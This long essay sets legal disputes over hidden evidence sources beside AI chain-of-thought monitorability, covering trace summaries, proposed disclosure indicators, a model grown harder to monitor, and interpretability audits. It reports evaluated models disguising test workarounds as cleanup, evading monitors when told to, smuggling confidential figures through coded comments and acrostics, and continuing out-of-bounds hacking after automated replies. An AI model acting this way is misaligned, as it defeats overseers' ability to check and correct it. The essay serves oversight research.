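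Jessica Carmichael, a defence lawyer, told Human Rights Watch that an agency becomes part of the prosecution team when it supplies evidence, however far back in the chain. Prosecutors in *Ali* warned that every court would then have to search for remote traces of surveillance. The burden seems manageable, since a judge could, as Carmichael suggested, order a few questions first and go further only if the answers justified it. In *United States v. Collins*, a case about attacks on websites by the activist network Anonymous, Judge Liam O'Grady told the prosecutors they were treating a simple inquiry to the agencies "like this is climbing Mount Everest". They agreed to ask about one matter, but plea bargains largely ended the case soon afterwards.

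Police can also promise a third party to keep a method secret. A cell-site simulator imitates a phone tower so nearby phones connect to it, which reveals their location. The FBI made local police sign agreements not to disclose the devices, and told them to use "additional and independent investigative means and methods" to avoid revealing them. In *Maryland v. Andrews* (2016), Baltimore police had used a simulator to find Kerron Andrews, a shooting suspect, in a house where they also found a gun. They had a court order meant for recording the numbers a phone calls, but they hadn't told the judge about the simulator. A Maryland appeals court held that they needed a warrant and upheld the suppression of the gun. It also criticised the secrecy agreement, because a court can't protect constitutional rights if the agreement stops police from telling it what they did.

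Agents hid a similar problem from the Arizona driver who learned only after his conviction that he had been pulled over in a wall stop. They had put a tracking device on his rental car without a warrant, then got local police to stop him over something attached to his windshield. The judge overturned his conviction because of the tracking and rejected the argument that the object on the windshield gave police an independent basis for the stop.

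Facial recognition can create the same difficulty, and it may also pick the wrong person. In Florida, police photographed a man selling $50 worth of crack cocaine, and an analyst used face-matching software to identify him as Willie Lynch. Lynch said he was not the seller, and his lawyers asked for the other faces that the software had returned. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court ruled against him under *Brady* because he could not show that any of the other faces resembled the seller's, which he could not do without seeing them. A New Jersey appeals court took a better approach in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), ordering prosecutors to disclose details of the software, including its error rates. The defence could then use those details to look for weaknesses without first having to prove that it would find any.

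### Summaries in place of originals

A court can respond to secrecy by refusing to rely on the evidence. In 2020 French police penetrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, and copied messages from tens of thousands of users. German prosecutors obtained the messages of users in Germany, while France kept the method secret on grounds of national defence. In April 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a national court must disregard evidence transferred in this way if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

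A defendant who relies on this ruling does not first have to prove that the police broke the law, so the government gains less by hiding how it got the evidence. But the ruling leaves national judges to decide what effective comment requires. A defendant who reads his own messages can dispute what they mean, but he may be unable to show that some are missing or altered without knowing how they were collected.

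American courts more often look for a substitute that protects the secret. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors give the defence a redacted document, a summary, or a statement admitting the relevant facts. At trial, a substitute must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence as the original would. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose, the judge can dismiss charges.

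The act does not prevent parallel construction. The drug agency's training material describes it as a tool for shielding information, and Arthur Rizer, the former prosecutor from the agency's tip unit, said it lets prosecutors "sanitize discovery". A judge can compare a summary only with the documents the government brings to court.

AI developers also provide summaries in place of the originals, but no judge reviews them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI gives API users summaries of its reasoning models' chains of thought and withholds the raw traces. Google's API returns a signed block of data that lets a conversation continue with its earlier reasoning intact but does not show the reasoning. Anthropic has one setting that returns a summary and another that omits the text. A signature lets the provider check that nobody has altered its model's reasoning between two requests,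 but it doesn't help users check whether a summary left out a hint that the raw trace mentioned.

Customers have no one like the judge to read both versions for them, and the company that wrote the summary has an interest in its model looking sensible. An outside evaluator could do this by checking a random sample of conversations to see whether the summaries keep the points that would change a reader's mind. The evaluator would need the raw reasoning traces, which most outsiders cannot get.

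### Five indicators for developers to report

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that developers regularly disclose five indicators. They treat monitoring as dependent on a chain of conditions. A model must need to write out its complex reasoning, the text must be readable and reflect the computation, a monitor must be able to use it to catch harmful behaviour, and reading it must provide information beyond what the monitor gets from watching the model's actions. They compiled 21 candidate measures, scored each from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as informativeness and ease of verification, and chose at least one for each condition. The last column of the table gives the result of their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which was the same for all three.

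| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Current disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant details of the model's design, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | An average score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from a set of tests for different kinds of unfaithful reasoning | Partial |
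| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that escape the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How well monitors do with the actions alone, the reasoning alone, and both | Full |

The first indicator includes architecture because a trace may leave out most of the reasoning. Some experimental models reason partly or wholly in internal numbers that never become text, and a trace from such a model could give readers a false sense of security. Outsiders also need access to traces to check the other four indicators, because they cannot repeat a developer's tests without the traces.

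Davies and Bearman want faithfulness measured with a set of tests because no single test covers every failure. Hint tests check for reasoning constructed after the answer, and tests that alter the trace check for text that the model needs but that doesn't describe its computation. A model could also hide information in its choice of words. To detect this, researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording held information that an ordinary reader would miss.

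The audit covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026. Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported on each indicator, but for four of the five indicators, no developer has reported more than partially. Even the full marks for uplift look generous, because Davies and Bearman typically mark a disclosure as partial if it covers a single domain or method, and the comparisons with and without reasoning that they cite for Anthropic come from one test of covert sabotage. All three companies received their best mark for uplift, which Davies and Bearman rated the hardest of the chosen indicators for an outsider to verify, at 2 out of 5.

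The first author assigned the scores and a co-author of an earlier version reviewed them, with advice from about ten researchers. They defined only the top and bottom of each scale, so small differences between candidates mean little. They also left out some informative measures because developers would be unlikely to reveal them. One was how much training pressure a developer had put on the reasoning text. They call this pressure the best-documented cause of obscured reasoning but say outsiders cannot verify it.

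### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI published such results when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." Its main tests gave the model ordinary tasks without encouraging it to hide anything, then asked a second model questions about what the first had done. Some questions were about whether a planted change, such as a hint, had influenced the answer, and others were about which steps the first model had taken or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

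The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. The new model scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths when the monitor saw only the chain of thought, and generally scored lower when the monitor also saw the actions.

Most of the drop came from short or empty traces. With both models at medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra wrote much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower on most tests. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length, but it remained on a test of destructive actions and on one of the health tests. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, GPT-6 Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says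 this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but does not treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's answers cited planted hints more often. In another test, both models smuggled the same confidential figures out in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions, so Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the figures. Readers could not tell this apart from real improvement by looking at a published average, which is a good reason to disclose examples along with scores.

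When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it also succeeded more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway because other tests suggested that it was more likely to respect safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed, since OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. However, the serious category includes acts such as deleting cloud data without permission, and OpenAI found that highly destructive acts are usually visible without the model's reasoning. The reduction is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

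GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That is somewhat reassuring, although such signs are less likely to appear when a model writes less reasoning.

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will mean a company's reputation suffers if it lets monitorability decline. They acknowledge that GPT-6 Astra is evidence against relying on this, since OpenAI attracted heavy scrutiny and released the model anyway. OpenAI has said it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but its system card does not give the limit. Disclosure still gave others information they could act on. Google DeepMind has since said that its Gemini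 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible.

### Secrecy and access for qualified outsiders

Police and developers both have good reasons to keep some things from the public. Police need to protect informants and intercepts. Rival developers can train their own models on a company's raw reasoning traces, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the model left out of its answer. If users could read every trace, they might also push a company to make the text presentable, which could make it less informative.

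Some of these reasons for withholding traces are stronger than others. The commercial reason should give way to a strong need to know more easily than the protection of informants does, because copying costs a company money, while exposure can get an informant killed. Dangerous content is a better reason for withholding, but it applies only to some traces. None of these reasons justifies keeping traces from an evaluator who can be trusted with them, just as the need for secrecy does not justify hiding a source from a judge.

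Davies and Bearman therefore limit access to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers, and evaluators who work inside the company. Several developers have already given METR, the evaluation organisation, raw traces from internal models under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw traces when a specific assurance task justifies it. Anthropic is warier about sharing model designs. It would generally try to share them if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it warns that they could leak.

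The British government's AI Security Institute showed what access to a model's raw reasoning trace can reveal. It put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where attacking targets on the internet was out of bounds. The model often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of these cases, the trace showed that it had recognised the replies as automated. An evaluator who saw only the actions might have concluded that the model thought a person had approved.

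Outside evaluators who depend on the developer for time and access can verify only what the developer chooses to show them. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less access. It had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning for two of them. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when measuring how often the new model wrote about being tested. Apollo warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence, because the testing period was short and the model was often aware of being tested.

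Foreign-intelligence cases suggest another weakness, since defendants may never see the papers used to justify the surveillance. If the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the judge examines these papers in private. Under the U.S. Code, the judge may show parts of them to the defendant only if that is necessary to decide accurately whether the surveillance was lawful. In 2014 a judge in Chicago ordered prosecutors to show the papers to the lawyers of Adel Daoud, a terrorism suspect, because the lawyers had security clearances. An appeals court reversed the order. Judge Ilana Rovner of that court agreed with the result but worried that a defendant can hardly show that a surveillance application contains false statements without reading it.

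A private review is much better than none, but a judge who hears from only one side may not know which statements to doubt. An evaluator who reads thousands of traces without knowing which answers users have disputed has the same problem. Evaluators would find more problems if users could send them disputed answers.

### One decision or an average

The legal duties concern particular cases, while Davies and Bearman's indicators are mostly averages. For example, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the FBI's own count of its searches for Americans' data, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Legislators can use these figures to judge whether the rules are working. A defendant cannot tell from them whether agents searched for his messages. He needs a notice for that, though it won't show him how often agents search for other people's messages.

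An average can also mislead someone who applies it to a single answer. Suppose a developer reports that when a hint changes its model's answer, the trace mentions the hint 90% of the time. If hints changed 500 of 10,000 answers, 450 traces would mention the hint and 9,550 would not. Hints would have changed 50 of those 9,550 answers, or about 0.5%. If hints changed 5,000 of the 10,000 answers instead, 5,500 traces would mention no hint, and hints would have changed 500 of those answers, or about 9%. The developer could report the same 90% in both cases. To judge how far to trust a trace, a reader also needs to know how often hidden influences occur in that kind of use, which the indicators do not cover.

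Current AI laws mainly require general disclosures. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and evaluations of each of their most advanced models. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also tell the state about certain incidents, such as when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

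None of these rules specifically requires the five indicators, and Davies and Bearman describe current reporting on monitorability as voluntary. Ansari points out that the thresholds in existing rules depend on the computing power used to train a model and create no duties that apply each time the model answers.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a case-by-case duty. It gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that uses another company's model may have only a summary of the model's reasoning to pass on, and no way to find out what the summary omitted.

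## Inspecting internal records and internal computation

A bank's explanation to a customer, like a police report given to a defendant, is only an account of what happened. Checking it requires looking at what is behind it, such as an officer's evidence, a prosecutor's notes or the numbers inside a model. American courts usually require a defendant to show that something is wrong before they allow this.

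### Challenging a sworn statement

In March 1976 two detectives in Dover, Delaware, applied for a warrant to search the apartment of Jerome Franks, a rape suspect. They swore that they had spoken in person to two people at his workplace, who said he usually wore clothes like the attacker's. Franks's lawyer said these two people would testify that the detectives had never interviewed them, and that although they might have talked to another officer, what they told him was "somewhat different" from what the detectives had sworn. Delaware's courts did not let defendants dispute the truth of a sworn warrant application, so they refused to hear the witnesses.

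In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), seven of the nine justices rejected that rule because it would let an officer lie to a magistrate and still benefit from the lie. They added that a magistrate is a weak safeguard because he or she hears only from the police, often in a hurry, and knows nothing that might contradict them.

The Court nevertheless made a hearing hard to get. The defendant must identify the false statement, give reasons for thinking it false, and allege that the officer lied or showed reckless disregard for the truth. The defendant must also support the allegation with sworn or otherwise reliable witness statements, or explain why there are none. The judge then sets the disputed statement aside and grants a hearing only if the rest of the application would not have justified the search. At the hearing, the defendant must prove it more likely than not that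 the officer lied or was reckless. If the defendant succeeds, the judge voids the warrant and excludes the evidence.

Franks could offer witnesses because his lawyer could ask Franks's colleagues whether the detectives had called. A defendant who suspects that an unnamed informant is really an intercepted phone call has nobody to ask. Colorado's supreme court tried to ease this problem by allowing a trial judge to order the police to name an informant, or produce the informant for private questioning, if the defendant had a good-faith factual basis for doubting the application. The Justice Department argued in a brief that this rule conflicted with the *Franks* threshold and with the government's right to protect informants.

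In a footnote in *Franks*, the Court wrote that the police cannot protect one officer's deliberate lie by laundering it through a second officer who believes it. To use this rule, the defendant has to trace the lie back to the first officer. Careless mistakes are not grounds for a challenge, and the Court admitted that the magistrate is then the citizen's only protection.

The same threshold would defeat almost any complaint about a model's reasoning. A user would have to identify the false sentence and produce evidence against it before anyone looked at the logs. The user would then have to show that the model had lied or been reckless, and even researchers with full access have no agreed way to do that.

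### The prosecutors' file in *Foster*

Timothy Foster stood trial for murder in Georgia in 1987. The prosecutors struck all four black people who could have served on the jury, and the trial judge accepted the reasons they gave. Years later, Foster used Georgia's public records law to obtain 103 pages of the prosecution's file.

The Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Foster v. Chatman* describes the prosecution's file. On four copies of the jury list, someone had highlighted the black jurors' names in bright green and added a key explaining that green "represents Blacks". Another page, headed "definite NO's", listed six names. The first five were the four black jurors the prosecutors struck and a fifth black juror whom the judge had excused.

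Stephen Lanier, the lead prosecutor, had given 11 reasons for striking one of the four, Marilyn Garrett. He told the trial court that he had considered her merely "questionable" and had decided only at the last minute to strike her, when the other juror's departure left him with a spare strike. Her name on the "definite NO's" list contradicted that story, and Georgia conceded that one of the two prosecutors had written the list. The file also contained a draft statement in which the office's investigator recommended Garrett "if we had to pick a black juror". Somebody had crossed that passage out, and it was missing from the version filed with the court. The Supreme Court ruled for Foster by seven votes to one.

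The notes still needed interpretation. Nobody could identify who wrote some of them, including one that read "NO. No Black Church". Neither prosecutor testified about the file, and both denied making the green marks in short written statements. Georgia argued that the prosecutors had tracked race only to be ready to defend their strikes, because the Court had decided *Batson* just months before the trial. The Court replied that this argument, which Georgia had not made in 30 years, "reeks of afterthought". It also compared the struck jurors with white jurors the prosecutors had accepted.

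The green marks alone would have been ambiguous, because a prosecutor trying to avoid discrimination might also have recorded each juror's race. The "definite NO's" list was much stronger evidence because it contradicted a specific account Lanier had given the court. Even so, a Georgia judge who had the whole file found no discrimination. Few defendants obtain such a file, and not every prosecutor keeps such notes.

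### Auditing surveillance applications

An audit does not require an accusation, which is especially useful for foreign-intelligence surveillance because the court that authorises it hears only from the government. In November 2000 the court raised concerns about errors in 75 FBI applications, and the following April the FBI adopted a set of checks called the Woods Procedures.

The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), describes the checks in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The agent on the case compiles a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in the application. If the application relies on an informant, the agent must confirm its description of the informant's reliability with the officer who handles that person. For a renewal, the agent must recheck every repeated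 statement. The agent and a supervisor then sign a form stating that they have verified each statement.

The checks failed badly in four applications to monitor Carter Page, who had been connected to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*, Horowitz (2019), then the department's inspector general, told a Senate committee that the first application contained seven significant inaccuracies and omissions, and that the total had reached 17 by the last. The applications relied heavily on reports from an informant, Christopher Steele. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on those reports, but the agents did not pass it on to the department's lawyers, and the three renewals left it out. The procedures also required the agents to show their description of Steele's reliability to the officer who handled him.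 They did not, and the officer said he would have rejected the description.

According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information*, the Justice Department concluded that it had lacked probable cause for the last two applications, "if not earlier". Horowitz's staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses to find the errors. They found no evidence that the case agents had committed intentional misconduct, but they also found the agents' explanations unsatisfactory. A *Franks* hearing might therefore have helped Page little, even if Page had known about the surveillance in time to ask for one.

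To find out whether the problem was more widespread, DOJ OIG visited eight FBI offices and selected 29 applications to monitor Americans and other US persons. The FBI could not find the original file for four of them. The other 25 all had apparent errors or poorly supported statements, an average of about 20 per application. DOJ and the FBI later reported 209 errors to the surveillance court.

| Kind of error | Number | Example |
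|---|---|---|
| Material to the case for surveillance | 4 | Leaving out that the target had praised an organisation to provoke the police |
| Departure from the source document | 93 | Naming the wrong country, on the wrong continent, as the one the target had returned from |
| Wrong date | 42 | Dating a review of records to November instead of July |
| Typing error | 38 | Quoting "I'll be ready" as "will be ready" |
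| No support found | 17 | Attributing a source's information to the target's relative |
| Wrong source | 15 | Attributing an informant's report to a search of public social media |

The errors in the last row matter most here because in each case the source stated to the court was not the actual one. The audit does not suggest that anyone did this on purpose.

The Justice Department, which had submitted the applications, also decided which errors were material, and concluded that none had undermined the case for surveillance. The auditors did not judge for themselves whether the errors were material. The overall error rate was fairly low. By the FBI's count, reviewers flagged 64 of about 2,651 factual statements (2.4%) in the first 14 applications. The auditors picked the 29 applications by judgement, not at random, so nobody can use them to estimate the error rate across the 3,399 applications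 of this kind from those five years.

The audit examined how applications were checked as well as the errors in them. A supervisor had to confirm every statement, but the only record of this was usually a signature. In 34 earlier reports, internal reviewers had found about 390 problems and classed none as material. The department's lawyers had told field offices in advance which applications they would review, but have since said they will stop doing so.

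Files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications. The FBI rebuilt them, then told the surveillance court that it had accounted for every file, without mentioning how many it had rebuilt. A rebuilt file can show that support for a statement exists, but not that the agent had seen that support before swearing to it.

The Woods Procedures have a more basic limit, because they check only what an application contains. The department's lawyers began separate reviews for omissions in May 2020. Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications* reports that 30 of the department's accuracy reviews turned up serious problems in two applications. A similar file for a wall stop could prove that the driver was doing 50 mph in a 45 mph zone and contain nothing about the tip. Someone who checks each step of a model's reasoning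 for accuracy can likewise miss the actual basis for its conclusion if the reasoning omits it.

### Tools for reading a model's activations

A model keeps no private notes about its motives, but researchers can record its activations. Three kinds of tool translate these numbers into words:

- **Sparse autoencoders** break an activation down into a small number of active features. For each position in the text, the investigator gets a list of the strongest features, with a short machine-written description of each.
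- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The investigator chooses a stretch of text, asks a question in ordinary English and gets an answer.
- **Natural-language autoencoders** write a description of an activation without being asked a particular question. The investigator chooses positions in the text and gets a passage of prose for each.

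Circuit tracing, which exposed the model that worked backwards from a user's answer to a cosine problem, follows how features affect one another. It scores the influence of one feature on another as

influence = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second.

Tracing every word of a long chain of thought this way takes a lot of computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a program that traces only a few words in each sentence. It starts with words the model was relatively uncertain about, replaces each one, lets the model finish the sentence again, and keeps the words whose replacement makes the most difference. It uses the circuits behind those words to build a map of how the sentences relate to one another. It then builds a second map from the model's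 ordinary activations for the written sentences and measures how much the two maps differ. A large difference suggests unfaithful reasoning.

Shen and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets. Their program returns only a score, which can indicate that a trace may be unfaithful but not what the model relied on instead. The labels in this kind of test come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, because nobody has a full record of the computation to compare with the text. A good result therefore means that the program's scores match those labels, which may be wrong about what the model did.

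### Finding something that researchers have hidden

Researchers often test such tools in auditing games. They train a model to hide something, such as an objective or a secret word, and see whether a tool helps an investigator find it. For example, Marks and colleagues used a model with a hidden objective in a 2025 study. According to Karvonen and colleagues, tools that read activations have clearly helped investigators in such games.

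A simple strategy can often reveal what a model is hiding. Suppose a model has learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The investigator looks at which concepts are active just before the model begins its reply and picks out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. One of them is likely to be the secret word, because the model's training makes it active even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

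### The CHIVE study

In August 2026 Karvonen and colleagues tested the three translation tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. To find it, they built a program called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for measuring how often the behaviour occurs.
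3. **Investigate.** Claude edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures the change. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

One of the behaviours was Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the random-number function. The model made it in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". In other experiments, Gemma made the mistake just as often when shown the function without the rest of the program, so the surrounding code did not cause it. Adding a comment that explained each input reduced the error rate only from about 87% to 73%. The names "upper" and "lower" produced errors 57% of the time, while "max" and "offset" produced them only about 7% of the time, so the mistake seems to depend on both names suggesting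 limits.

CHIVE also found unfaithful reasoning. The researchers asked a small reasoning model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only 4 times in 30.

### Why the tools did not help

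Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor model read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Edits labelled "yes" had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and edits labelled "no" had changed it by at most 15. The predictor either worked from the conversation alone or could also use one tool up to five times.

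The table gives the results for 1,294 predictions about Gemma-3-27B. A score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools did not help with a second target model either. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on the natural-language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want this result.

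The tools did influence the predictors. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated software tool described in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. It wrongly lowered its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter, from 0.56 to 0.32. In other cases, a description corrected a bad guess, but gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

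The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. The predictor received an explicit statement of the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Weaker clues were more common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation alone.

This is probably why the tools do better in auditing games. A secret word stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. But the names "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so any model that reads the code will represent them, whether or not they cause a mistake. The investigator then has to work out which of many ordinary concepts caused the mistake, rather than spot one that is out of place.

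Some researchers defend the tools as a source of ideas for an investigator to test by other means, but Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that it is easier to come up with possible causes than to find ways of choosing between them.

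The study did not test some important methods. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because suppressing a feature and watching the result is close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This rule excluded the kind of intervention that Lindsey and colleagues used to confirm the cosine example and that Li and colleagues used on security flaws. The researchers did not test circuit tracing either, and they suggest that finding a cause may require that sort of access.

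The test also covers only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain, and anyone can check that explanation by making the edit. The researchers are mainly concerned with questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The tools failed on easier questions, which is a reason to distrust their answers to these.

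Asking a model about its own behaviour may be no better than asking another model. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and used the same data to train each to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. But an earlier study of the same two models found that they had some special insight into themselves, so the question remains open.

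### What a note proves and what an activation proves

The "definite NO's" list recorded a decision in words, and one of the people who made that decision wrote it before the strikes. An activation usually shows only that a concept was present when the model wrote a particular word. In that respect it resembles the green highlighting, which proved that the prosecutors' office had kept track of race but was also consistent with Georgia's innocent explanation.

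A description from a natural-language autoencoder looks more like a note because it is in plain English, but a program other than the model under investigation wrote it. The lawyers in *Foster* argued about who had written "No Black Church", whereas the source of an activation's description is known. The autoencoder can also be wrong, as it was about the streamers.

Activations have two advantages over a prosecutor's notes. A model always produces activations when it answers, whereas a prosecutor can choose not to take notes. Researchers can also change an activation and run the model again to see whether the answer changes, which gives evidence of cause that reading alone rarely provides.

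### Random checks and hearings

*Franks* requires evidence from the defendant before granting a hearing, partly because Delaware had warned that hearings would burden the courts and that defendants would use them to fish for information or expose informants. These concerns mostly don't apply to testing a model. Karvonen and colleagues paid about a dollar for Claude to run one full set of experiments, not counting the cost of running the target model, and editing a prompt puts no informant at risk. If a user suspects that a particular detail changed an answer, the developer could remove it and rerun the model without first requiring proof that anything was wrong.

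Users will still suspect only some of the influences that matter, and a hidden influence works best when the answer looks ordinary, so random audits carry over to language models better than *Franks* hearings do. They also avoid a weakness of the FBI's reviews, because an auditor can sample finished conversations, and neither the model nor the developer's staff can prepare for that. CHIVE investigates only behaviour that a screening model finds surprising, so it is not a random audit and would pass over an answer that looks as ordinary as a routine traffic stop.

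Checking a sampled conversation is harder than choosing the sample. The FBI's auditors could simply check whether a document in the file supported each sentence. A model's answer has no such file, so the auditor has to guess which detail to remove. Suppose that 2% of answers have a hidden basis. If the auditor always recognises one, a random sample of 150 will contain at least one detected case with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. If the auditor guesses the right detail only a third of the time, the probability falls to about 63%.

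Rare failures are even harder to find by sampling. If one answer in 10,000 has a hidden basis, even a perfect auditor must check about 30,000 answers for the same 95% chance of finding one. A complaint from a user who noticed something odd could lead the auditor to one much sooner.

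## Penalties, immunity and the incentive to conceal

American courts exclude much of the evidence that police obtain illegally, and developers can lower a model's reward in training for behaviour they want to stop. These penalties apply only if somebody notices the wrongdoing, so they can encourage concealment as well as better conduct.

### Does losing the evidence deter police?

The exclusionary rule is meant to deter illegal searches by "removing the incentive to disregard" the Fourth Amendment, as the Supreme Court put it in *Elkins v. United States* (1960). The Court conceded in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that the rule can influence only officers who want a conviction. For example, Texas deputies found nothing when they searched Alek Schott's car, so there was no evidence to exclude.

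Exclusion also takes away only what the illegal search produced, so officers would be no worse off than if they hadn't searched, even if courts discovered every violation. If courts discover only half, the other half still yield usable evidence, and officers gain on average from searching illegally unless something else, such as a lawsuit, offsets that gain.

Nobody records the searches that officers decide against, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of deterrence. Many compared periods before and after *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), in which the Supreme Court imposed the exclusionary rule on all state courts. In *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (1970), Dallin Oaks did this with Cincinnati arrests for offences that often involve searches, such as gambling and carrying weapons. He saw no obvious effect but concluded that his data could neither prove nor disprove deterrence.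 In *United States v. Janis* (1976), the Supreme Court reviewed the existing research and found every study flawed.

Myron Orfield interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers for *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence* (1987). They said that having evidence excluded had taught them to search more carefully and use warrants more often. But these were specialists who often went to court, and they were describing their own conduct. A patrol officer may never hear that a judge excluded the evidence from an arrest made months earlier.

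### How the penalty rewards concealment

In *Effect of Mapp v. Ohio on Police Search-and-Seizure Practices in Narcotics Cases* (1968), Columbia University law students compared officers' accounts of New York drug arrests before and after *Mapp*. After the ruling, officers reported finding drugs hidden on suspects less often, and reported seeing suspects drop drugs more often. An officer who sees drugs fall to the ground doesn't need to justify a search. The students concluded that some officers were making up these accounts, though some of the change could be genuine, since officers who search fewer people will find a larger share of their drugs in the open.

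A little algebra shows why a rational officer might. Let *p* be the chance that a court excludes the evidence if the officer reveals its source, and *q* the chance if the officer conceals it. Let *L* be what the officer loses through exclusion, and *c* the cost of arranging the concealment. Concealment pays if

(p − q) × L > c.

If concealment cuts the chance of exclusion from 90% to 10%, it is worth up to 0.8 × *L*. A harsher penalty raises *L*, which makes concealment more valuable. A court could add a separate penalty for concealment, but with a 10% chance of discovery, that penalty would have to be eight times *L* to cancel the benefit. Better detection raises *q*, which makes both concealment and the original violation less attractive.

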